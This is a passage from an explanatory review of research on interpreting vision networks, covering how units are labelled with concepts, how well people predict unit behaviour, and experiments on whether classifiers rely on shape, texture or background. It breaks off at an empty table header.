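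A longer label can raise a unit's IoU. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, of which 200 lie on bullrings and 250 on tennis courts. Bullrings cover 300 pixels in the collection and tennis courts cover 500. The IoU for "bullring" is 200 / 1,100, or 18%. For "bullring OR tennis court", it is 450 / 1,350, or 33%.

Plain dissection labelled the network's unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept label, which includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields, has an IoU of 0.17. The unit responds to sports fields, and "bullring" was the closest single-word label.

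Across all units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single-concept labels to 0.099 with labels of up to ten concepts. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the search for longer labels also includes all the shorter ones. An increase of two thirds is still substantial, but even the longer labels leave most of the units' behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggest noisy activations, mistakes by the units and concepts missing from the list as possible reasons.

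They also inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They judged 40 of them (31%) to be polysemantic. The other 88 units fell into three groups:

- For 50 units, the concepts in the label were related in meaning, such as different kinds of tower.
- For 28, the concepts looked alike but had little else in common. One label was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the unit turned out to respond to vertical rails, which the concept list lacks.
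- For 10, the unit responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue.

The rail unit is a reason to be cautious about object labels in general. A method that could assign only one concept to each unit might well have labelled the rail unit a cradle detector and counted it as an object unit.

Mu and Andreas also found that the network classified scenes somewhat more accurately when units with better-fitting labels were active (a correlation of 0.31 across units), though this doesn't show that those units caused the higher accuracy.

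### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict its response to a new image. Several experiments have tested whether people can do this, some using real photographs and others using synthetic images that a computer adjusts until they activate the unit strongly.

Gale and colleagues first tested whether people see any object in the synthetic images. Over 300 participants looked at panels of 100 such images per unit and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. A shared colour, shape or texture counted as a "no". At least 80% of viewers said "yes" for only 4.3% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 3.1% of those in fc6. The figure was 59.3% for the output units, which are trained to identify named classes.

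Using IoU, Bau and colleagues had counted 49 object units among the 256 in that convolutional layer (19%), so the number of object units depends heavily on the method. People saw dogs in one unit's synthetic images, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but its highest CCMAS was for the class "monitor".

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how covering part of an image affects a unit's activation. They took photographs that strongly activate a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square patch, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Most of them first saw nine reference images for the unit.

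Guessing gives 50% accuracy. People who saw no reference images reached 60%, presumably because covering the main object or a detailed area is usually more harmful than covering blank sky. A rule of always leaving the most prominent object visible scored 63%. Accuracy rose to about 67% with synthetic reference images and 66–67% with real photographs. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better.

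People learned a little about each unit from reference images, but no more from synthetic images than from ordinary photographs. Synthetic images were expected to help more because they were supposed to separate the feature that causes the response from whatever tends to appear beside it. The test may partly explain this result, since a square patch can cover half of a dog's head and half of the wall behind it. Results also differed a lot between units.

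People do much better when the choice is easier. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used a task in which people see photographs that activate a unit most and least, then decide which of two new photographs activates it more. One new photograph comes from the top of the unit's range and the other from the bottom, so chance is again 50%. They replaced the people with a model that measures how similar two images look, and its scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores for individual units.

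Zimmermann and colleagues then used the automated score to pick out the easiest and hardest units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The score predicted an accuracy of 99% for the easiest units in both networks, and 63% and 59% for the hardest. When a new group of 236 people was tested, their accuracy was close to these predictions. Zimmermann and colleagues also scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, and found that the more accurate models tended to have units that were harder to interpret.

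A person can score 99% on this task with only a very rough idea of what the unit detects. Someone who knows only that unit 1199 responds to butterflies would choose correctly between one of the 60 photographs that activate it most and one that doesn't activate it. The task doesn't test the middle of the activation range, where most of the Monarchs are.

### Which scores can be trusted?

Judging a label by a unit's top images has a similar weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate it with a unit that fires for pets and a collection of six animal pictures, of which three show cats or dogs:

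| Label | Share of the unit's images that fit the label | Share of the label's images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a unit responds to all pets and nothing else. Precision, which is what a person judges from the unit's top images, doesn't distinguish the label "pet" from "animal", because every pet is an animal. Recall doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", because the unit responds to all of those too. IoU is highest only for the correct label, "pet".

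Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks on 18 methods for scoring how well a label fits a unit. The first check removed half of the concept's marks at random, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The second added as many false marks as there were true ones, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound score should drop in both checks. A score based only on the images that activate the unit never dropped in the second. IoU dropped for 94% of units in the first check and for almost all of them in the second. Only four other methods passed both, including the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept.

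Most failures came from rare concepts, as in the Monarch problem. Balanced accuracy, in the form Bau and colleagues used for the airplane unit, dropped for only 64% of units when the label was too narrow. If a unit responds to airplanes and a few other rare things, the extra responses barely lower its score as an airplane detector.

Tests on generated pictures also favour labels that are too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues report two measures for LINE. Only the correlation over ordinary images is of a kind that passed the checks, and LINE did poorly on it.

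Passing the checks is a minimum requirement. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested units whose correct label they already knew, correlation was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1. IoU scored 0.81, and judging labels by the images that activate the unit scored 0.67. So IoU is a reasonable measure, and the low values that most object units get on it are worth taking seriously, although the threshold limits how high those values can be.

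Having people check a label against all images, not only those that activate the unit most, used to be too expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that it would cost about $600 for one label of one unit. They reduced the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720 by showing raters mainly the images that most affect the correlation between the unit's activation and the concept's presence, and by combining several ratings of each image with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to appear in it.

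They also had to deal with careless answers. Their raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, raters with that error rate would correctly mark about 43 of those 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 of the others.

In one comparison of labelling methods for vision models, weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" were the best labels, ahead of descriptions written by language models. This makes sense if many units respond to several things, as Mu and Andreas found, because a weighted sum can include several concepts.

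### Are single units the right thing to label?

The rotation test showed that AlexNet's units fit nameable concepts better than random mixtures of units do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* instead compares the units with the principal components of the activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, explanations based on these directions were more complete and easier for people to interpret than those based on single units.

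*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that such results reflect old networks more than units in general. Cammarata had helped find a famous polysemantic unit in InceptionV1, the original GoogLeNet, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the units in that network's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had units for broader concepts, such as cars of every kind, instead of units that each responded to several unrelated concepts.

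If this holds for other designs, the 31% of polysemantic units in ResNet-18 may partly result from how people built and trained networks at the time. It would also remove one reason for misleading labels. But a unit can be easy to interpret and still miss most examples of its concept, as unit 1199 does.

The other 2026 results on single units come from language models, whose inputs are text. Cammarata estimates that in one of them, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of units have one main job if a unit's positive and negative activations are counted separately. The figure depends on how many weak activations are included. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used written descriptions of units to predict whether a unit would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison was random text. Passages on related topics would be a harder comparison,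 for the same reason that a butterfly unit should be tested against other orange insects.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with measurements on 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their units to process each piece of text, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so even if each unit is readable, there is more to read.

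Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) examined both what makes a unit fire and what it adds to the model's output. One unit fires for a password-cracking tool and for a Gospel author because it adds the name "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In a second part, they tested selected units as detectors of harmful text. The units generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

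## What shows that classifiers rely on texture or background?

Most of the evidence that classifiers rely on texture or background comes from experiments in which researchers alter one aspect of a photograph, such as an animal's fur or the lawn behind it, and check whether the network's answer changes. Researchers can learn which cues a classifier uses this way without examining its individual units.

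### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from the images. They turned 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck, into black silhouettes and edge drawings. Four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) classified 44–54% of the silhouettes correctly, compared with 75% for people. On the edge drawings, the networks were correct 18–40% of the time, compared with 87% for people.

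The networks may have failed because they depend on texture, or because they had trained only on photographs and networks often do badly on kinds of pictures that are new to them. Cue-conflict images were meant to avoid the second problem, because they look more like photographs and contain both shape and texture.

Geirhos and colleagues made these images by style transfer, which uses the units of a trained network to define both cues. The object photograph supplies the shape, in the form of the activations it produces at each position. The texture image supplies a table of sums, one for every pair of units i and j in a layer:

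G(i,j) = a(i,1) · a(j,1) + a(i,2) · a(j,2) + … + a(i,P) · a(j,P)

Here a(i,p) is the activation of unit i at position p, and P is the number of positions. The table records which units fire together but not where they fire. A computer then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations resemble those of the object photograph and its table resembles that of the texture image. The new image might have a cat's contours and the texture of an elephant's skin.

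The 1,280 cue-conflict images were made with 48 texture images, three per category. All four networks had classified every source image correctly, so a network that missed the cat in a cue-conflict image had recognised the same cat in the original photograph.

People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 labels to the same 16 categories. An answer counted as a shape answer if it named the category that supplied the shape, and as a texture answer if it named the one that supplied the texture. The percentages leave out all other answers:

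| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Changing the training images can reverse the preference for texture, so it is not built into the design of these networks. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave 81% shape answers on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.

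Ordinary training may fail to produce this result partly because ImageNet hardly requires it. Brendel and Bethge built bag-of-local-features networks, versions of ResNet-50 that combine evidence from small patches and can't use how distant parts of an image are arranged. With patches of only 9 by 9 pixels, the correct label was among the network's top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Local patches are therefore enough for much of the task, though an ordinary network may still use more than local patches.

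### Three objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert and colleagues argue that these images make networks look more dependent on texture than they are, and people more dependent on shape.

Their first objection is that the texture in a cue-conflict image also carries colour and pieces of local shape. This is likely because of how style transfer works. If one of the units in the table G fires on eyes, the new image needs something like an eye somewhere to match the table. A network that classifies the image as "elephant" may be responding to small contours as well as to skin texture.

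They also object that the texture covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape appears only where the object is. A network that adds up evidence over all positions will therefore get more evidence for the texture's category.

The third objection concerns the people. The icons they clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports the first objection. Across many networks, how well a network recognised the shapes in cue-conflict images depended on how well it recognised edge drawings and had little to do with how well it recognised silhouettes. So even the "shape" in these images is mostly local. People also found the textures hard to identify. Agreement between viewers was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0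 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Kim and colleagues also show that the size of the preference for texture over shape depends partly on how answers are counted. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 labels, they named the shape's class in 4% of cases and the texture's class in 21%. When they were limited to a preselected set of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Of the answers that matched either shape or texture, 16% followed shape by the first count and 40% by the second.

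### Removing one cue at a time

Instead of making two cues compete, Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy drops. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and four alterations:

- To remove global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3-by-3 grid of squares and shuffled them.
- To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
- To remove texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges.
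- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to grey.

Twenty people took the same test. This time they chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons, and could click "not clear". The results are the accuracy on altered photographs as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals:

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
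| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP's image network | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The first five networks are convolutional and the last three are transformers. The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture, which is the basis for the claim that such networks are "not biased towards texture". A modern training recipe more than doubled ResNet-50's score without local shape, but EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, which are newer designs, scored even lower than the standard ResNet-50. CLIP's image network came closest to people on every alteration except the removal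 of colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

Modern training methods often cover parts of photographs or mix pieces of different ones. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this could make shuffled squares more familiar to networks trained this way. Part of the improvement may therefore come from practice with broken-up images.

Two of the researchers' choices affect the exact figures. First, they mostly selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape, so texture mattered more than the 16-category test suggests. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebras, guacamole, corn and stone walls. Second, the researchers counted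 an answer as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 50%. When they counted the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy without local shape, rather than 28%.

Which cues matter most also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections of aerial and satellite images and five of medical images. Removing texture hurt the aerial and satellite classifiers much more than it hurt classifiers of everyday photographs, probably because classes such as farmland and housing consist of repeated patterns. Most of the medical classifiers depended heavily on colour, except the one trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour.

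### Seams between the squares

Each square in the 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, much wider than the 9-pixel patches a bag-of-local-features network needs to classify images fairly well. If an ordinary ResNet-50 worked the same way, shuffling the squares should barely lower its accuracy. Its drop to 28% means either that it uses contours that continue from one square to the next, or that the artificial edges between squares interfere with its classification.

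To separate these explanations, Burgert and colleagues copied only the lines between shuffled squares onto the unshuffled photograph:

| | Grid | Lines only | Shuffled squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 by 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 by 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 8 by 8 | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling always does more harm than the lines alone, so the lines can't account for all of the damage. But for the standard ResNet-50, they account for two fifths to half of the loss. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so the artificial edges don't cause all of that share. Even so, 28% probably overstates how much this network depends on local shape. The result for ConvNeXt V2 is more convincing, because the lines alone lower its score by only 9 points.

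The texture filter has the opposite weakness, because it leaves much of the texture in place. Burgert and colleagues measured what remained after each alteration, using a texture score that combines local contrast with fine detail and a shape score that compares edges before and after. The filter left 52% of the texture score and 80% of the shape score. Shuffling image patches in a 6-by-6 grid left all of the texture score and 18% of the shape score. They were therefore comparing the removal of about half the texture with the removal of most of the shape.

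### Matching the damage

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) bases a direct reply on the point that an alteration can reduce accuracy either because the network relies on the altered cue or because the alteration destroys more of the information that distinguishes the categories. A fair comparison of two cues therefore needs alterations that destroy equal amounts of that information.

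Some researchers argue that the usual shape scores can't show whether a classifier relies on texture or background. Moving a photograph five pixels to the side greatly reduces those scores, although the object is as recognisable as before.

Their alternative starts with wavelet features, which measure patterns at several scales by a fixed formula without any trained network. Using the original photographs, they find the combinations of these features that best separate the 16 categories. They then compute

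J = (spread between categories) / (spread within categories)

and define the damage done by an alteration as

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

The semantic degradation index (SDI) is 0 if the categories remain as distinct as before, and 0.5 if the ratio J falls by half.

Jiang and colleagues blurred photographs to remove texture and warped them to remove shape, varying the strength of each change. When they compared blurred and warped photographs with similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur. By this measure, the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the ranking by Burgert and colleagues.

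The matching alone doesn't explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. Warping bends contours but doesn't cut them, so a warped muzzle still looks much like a muzzle. Blurring softens contours as well as texture. In their measurements, a moderate blur lowered one of the two shape scores to 0.57, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may be a loss of local shape. SDI also depends on one fixed set of features, so two alterations that do equal damage by this measure may remove different amounts of the information a network uses.

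At one representative pair of settings, the five convolutional networks kept an average of 68% of their accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Five transformers kept about 84% after either change. Whichever cue convolutional networks rely on more, the gap between texture and shape in this test is much smaller than the gap between 80% and 28%.

### Preference and reliance

A cue-conflict test measures preference, which is the cue that determines the network's answer when two cues disagree, while cue removal measures reliance, which is how much accuracy the network loses when one cue is weak or absent. The two tests can therefore give different results even if both are free of flaws.

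Suppose that in a photograph of a cat, the texture adds 6 to the score for "cat", the shape adds 4, and the best competing label scores 3. If we remove the texture, "cat" still wins by 4 to 3. If we remove the shape instead, it wins by 6 to 3, so either cue alone is enough. But if we give the cat an elephant's skin, "elephant" gets 6 and "cat" gets 4. The network would follow texture in every conflict of this kind, even though removing the texture would not lower its accuracy.

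The share of shape answers also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. Kim and colleagues compare a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures with one that recognises 80% and 20%. Both have the same share of shape answers. A change in training that only makes a network worse at textures will raise this share without making it better at recognising shapes.

Kim and colleagues therefore test the cues in separate pictures. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each picture, they find the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels. First place scores 1, second place 1/2, third place 1/3 and so on. The average over the shape pictures is the network's shape sensitivity, and texture sensitivity works the same way. Texture preference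 is then

texture sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

A ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. The new score doesn't prove that the network uses both cues equally. Kim and colleagues chose classes and pictures in which the cues are clear and balanced, so a result near one half partly reflects their choices. The two cues also never conflict in these pictures, so the test doesn't show which one the network would follow if they did.

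Both the cue-removal and cue-conflict results show that a standard ResNet-50 can classify most objects without their overall layout. It kept 83% of its accuracy when the large squares were shuffled, and it usually did not classify cue-conflict images by shape. Researchers still dispute whether the local cues it uses are mostly texture or mostly small pieces of shape. The 2026 replies have not settled this, and the answer depends heavily on how a test separates the two.

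### Exchanging the background

It is easier to separate an object from its background than to separate its shape from its texture, because the two occupy different pixels. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used this to build ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They made several versions of each test photograph:

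| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | replaced by a black box | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with copies of a strip of background | unchanged |
| No-FG | blacked out along its outline | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another photograph of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a photograph of a random class |
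| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a photograph of the next class in a fixed order |

The most useful comparison is between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. In both, the researchers cut out the object and pasted it onto a new background, so both have rough edges and other traces of editing. They differ in whether the background fits the class. Xiao and colleagues call the difference in accuracy the background gap. These are three of the ImageNet-trained networks they tested:

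| Network | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |

The gap was 6 to 14 points across all the ImageNet-trained networks, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on photographs from the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or its larger number of photographs could explain the difference, but found neither had much effect.

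ResNet-50 lost 14 points between Original and Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class. This is more than twice the background gap. Comparing only the original photographs with random backgrounds would have put the effect of background at 20 points, although 14 of those points are lost even when the background fits the class.

Networks can also learn to classify some photographs from backgrounds alone. When trained on photographs with the objects removed, they correctly labelled about 40–50% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds contain information about the class, but not how much of it an ordinary network uses. ImageNet-trained networks correctly labelled only 12–21% of the Only-BG-T pictures.

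Two other figures from the paper describe worst cases, and most backgrounds mislead the network much less often. For 87.5% of objects, a search found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. A single insect background made one ResNet-50 classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

The second figure is the roughly 35% of images that Xiao and colleagues counted as needing their background, because the network labelled the original correctly but failed on the Mixed-Rand version. That network was trained on ImageNet-9 itself, which is the more background-dependent kind. "Need" is too strong a word for some of these images, because the failure could also come from misleading cues in the new background or from the pasting itself, and the test can't separate these causes from the loss of the old background.

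Xiao and colleagues believe that networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the object in most ImageNet photographs. This is plausible, but they report no tests of people on the same altered images.

### Do better networks rely less on background?

More accurate networks are less easily misled by a wrong background, but they also get more information from backgrounds. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) found both effects across 32 networks. They covered the object in each photograph with a white patch and tested whether the networks could still label it. ResNet-18 correctly labeled 74.3% of the unaltered photographs and 0.9% of the covered ones. A much larger network correctly labeled 87.4% and 5.9%. When the researchers instead kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture, the more accurate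 networks lost less accuracy.

These two findings are compatible, because a network can learn that a racket often appears on a tennis court and still recognise a racket on a white page. Background information causes errors when it outweighs the evidence from the object, as it does when Network A classifies the cow on the beach.

More recent measurements on ImageNet-9 still show the gap. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, report results for DINOv2, a family of transformers that learn from unlabelled images. The medium-sized version scored 93.1% on Mixed-Same and 87.1% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points. The larger one had a gap of 5.3 points. Both are far more accurate on pasted objects than the ResNet-50 of 2020, but their background gaps are about as large as its gap.

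Aniraj and colleagues reduced the gap to 2.4 points with a two-stage network. The first stage receives the whole photograph and marks the parts that belong to the object. The second stage receives only those parts and predicts the label. The background still has some effect, perhaps because the first stage sometimes marks the wrong parts.

The gap is larger for some image networks trained on captioned pictures. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three training methods. For each, the researchers froze the trained network and trained only a new readout on the original ImageNet-9 photographs. Accuracy dropped by 6 to 7 points on Mixed-Same and by 17 to 19 points on Mixed-Rand, which puts the background gap at 11 to 12 points. The readout may account for part of the gap because it learned from nine broad classes whose backgrounds help identify them. The networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the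 same classes also had large gaps.

Removing the background can have an even greater effect, at least in object retrieval, where a network has to find the matching object in a collection of images. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026), DINOv3-L, a successor to DINOv2, ranked a correct match first in 79.8% of searches with full images and 47.8% with just the object's pixels. EVA-02-CLIP dropped from 76.7% to 37.0%. A classifier only has to choose a label, so these losses don't carry over directly to classification.

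### Backgrounds from near to far

The backgrounds in Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand either fit the object or are random. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how accuracy changes as the background becomes less and less related to the object.

The researchers measured the distance between classes using the readouts of ten ImageNet classifiers. In each readout, a class c has a list of weights w(1,c), …, w(n,c), one for each unit. The distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Two classes are close if their scores depend on the same units in similar ways, as one would expect for two kinds of bird. The researchers put the distances from the ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

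They then removed the object from each of 1,137 photographs and filled the hole with matching scenery. They pasted new objects into each background, varying how similar the new object's class was to that of the removed one. A background that had held a tropical bird might receive another bird, a reptile or a television.

All 35 networks that Bersch and colleagues tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the nearest classes and the farthest. The decline remained when they accounted for the object's size and position, the particular object and background, and how visible the pasted edges were. The networks included convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP, whose training on captions didn't remove the effect.

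The decline depends on how one measures distance. It reappeared when the researchers used distances from other networks that had learned without labels, with a new readout trained on top. The curves looked different with distances based on word meanings or on a dictionary's hierarchy of nouns. The decline seems to depend on how similarly a classifier treats two classes, which may differ from how related people consider them.

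The effect also varied between scenes. Backgrounds from nature caused most of the average decline. A smaller group, more often places built or used by people, had the reverse effect and made objects from distant classes easier for the networks to recognise. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they have not tested this.

In the same study, accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower with the object alone on a plain or noisy background than on the original photographs. With the background alone, six representative networks named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 labels. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one. So the object provides most of the evidence, but the background often narrows down the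 choice.

### Airplanes and dogs

The effect of the background varies greatly between objects. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest pairing, the one that gives each kind of object a different kind of background and has the lowest average accuracy. Li then tested the other half on that pairing with new photographs. Li excluded classifiers whose accuracy changed noticeably when an object was pasted back into its own photograph. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one, so backgrounds that are difficult for some classifiers tend to be difficult for others.

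Most of the difference came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. These are some of the average changes in accuracy for the 20 classifiers that chose the pairing, compared with the same objects on plain grey:

| Object | Sky | Clouds | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −6 points | −4 | −44 | −37 | −51 |
| Truck | −1 | −1 | −19 | −21 | −7 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

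Airplanes were no easier to recognise even against sky than against plain grey, but they were harder to recognise against backgrounds where they rarely appear. No background had much effect on how well dogs were recognised, possibly because more than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dogs and Li's scoring adds up the probabilities of all of them.

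## Do object units respond to shape, texture or surroundings?

The tests of texture and background altered a photograph and recorded the network's answer. Ordinary photographs are not enough to show what makes an object unit fire, so an experimenter has to make the same kind of alteration and record the unit's response.

### Fur and cats in the same pixels

Suppose that every cat in a collection is furry and nothing else is. The collection has 1,000,000 pixels, and cats cover 20,000 of them. Unit A responds to the shape of a cat and unit B to fur. Each is active on 10,000 pixels, 8,000 of them on cats and 2,000 just outside, because coarse activation maps spill over the edges. For both units, the IoU with "cat" is

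8,000 / (10,000 + 20,000 − 8,000) = 36%

Adding "fur" to the list of concepts wouldn't distinguish the two units. The fur covers the same 20,000 pixels, so both would also score 36% on that concept.

A few exceptions in the collection make little difference. If 500 of unit B's active pixels are on fur rugs instead of cats, its IoU with "cat" falls to 7,500 / 22,500, or 33%. Dissection will still label both units "cat" unless the concept list includes fur.

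A third unit, C, might fire over the cat because of the sofa around it. Pictures that separate the cues would tell the three units apart:

| Picture | A (shape) | B (fur) | C (sofa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | active | active | active |
| Cat with elephant skin on a sofa | active | inactive | active |
| Cat on a beach | active | active | inactive |
| Fur-covered teapot on a beach | inactive | active | inactive |

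Real units may respond to several cues at once, so the experimenter would have to compare how strongly they respond.

People called one unit a window detector, but Bau and colleagues' method labelled it "chequered". Windows with many panes are chequered, so both labels can fit the same photographs. Testing the unit on a chessboard and a shop window with a single pane would separate the labels, because only one fits each image. Dissection also cannot label a unit by shape alone, because the Broden collection has no shape concepts, as Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shape or Texture*. It can only name a unit that responds to round outlines after something that is often round.

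### Plain shapes

The simplest way to remove texture and surroundings is to show a unit plain shapes. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes such a test on AlexNet, using 362 shapes from an earlier experiment on V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual cortex. Many AlexNet units responded to particular curves along a shape's boundary, even when the shape moved.

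Other units respond regardless of arrangement. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) compares varied synthetic images that all activate the same unit of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. One unit responded to a dark grid wherever the lines fell and however the grid was rotated. Another responded to a circular pattern only in the right place, but the pattern's colour and size could vary. The paper places the units of early and middle layers on a range between these two.

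So single units can be sensitive to shape, but a curve is much simpler than a cat. Most object units are in later layers.

### Shape and texture in a whole layer

Islam and colleagues estimated how much of each layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They took photographs that contain a single object and used style transfer to redraw each one in five textures. They then formed two kinds of pair:

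- A shape pair is the same photograph in two different textures.
- A texture pair is two photographs of different kinds of object in the same texture.

Let a and b be a unit's activations for the first and second picture of a pair. Over many pairs of one kind, the unit's correlation is

ρ = Cov(a, b) / √(Var(a) · Var(b))

Suppose a unit's activations are 9 and 8 for the two versions of a dog, 5 and 5 for a chair, and 2 and 1 for a bus. Its correlation ρ over shape pairs is close to 1 because changing the texture hardly affects its activation. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the mutual information between the paired activations a and b is at least −½ log(1 − ρ²). Real activations often fit that assumption badly because many of them are exactly zero.

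Adding up the correlations of all units in a layer gives a score S for shape pairs and a score T for texture pairs. With a baseline score B, and all three on a suitable scale, the share of the layer that encodes shape is

e^S / (e^S + e^T + e^B)

and the share for texture has e^T on top. The remainder covers everything else. These are some of the results for networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on the repainted ones made by Geirhos and colleagues:

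| Layer | Shape, ordinary | Texture, ordinary | Shape, repainted | Texture, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
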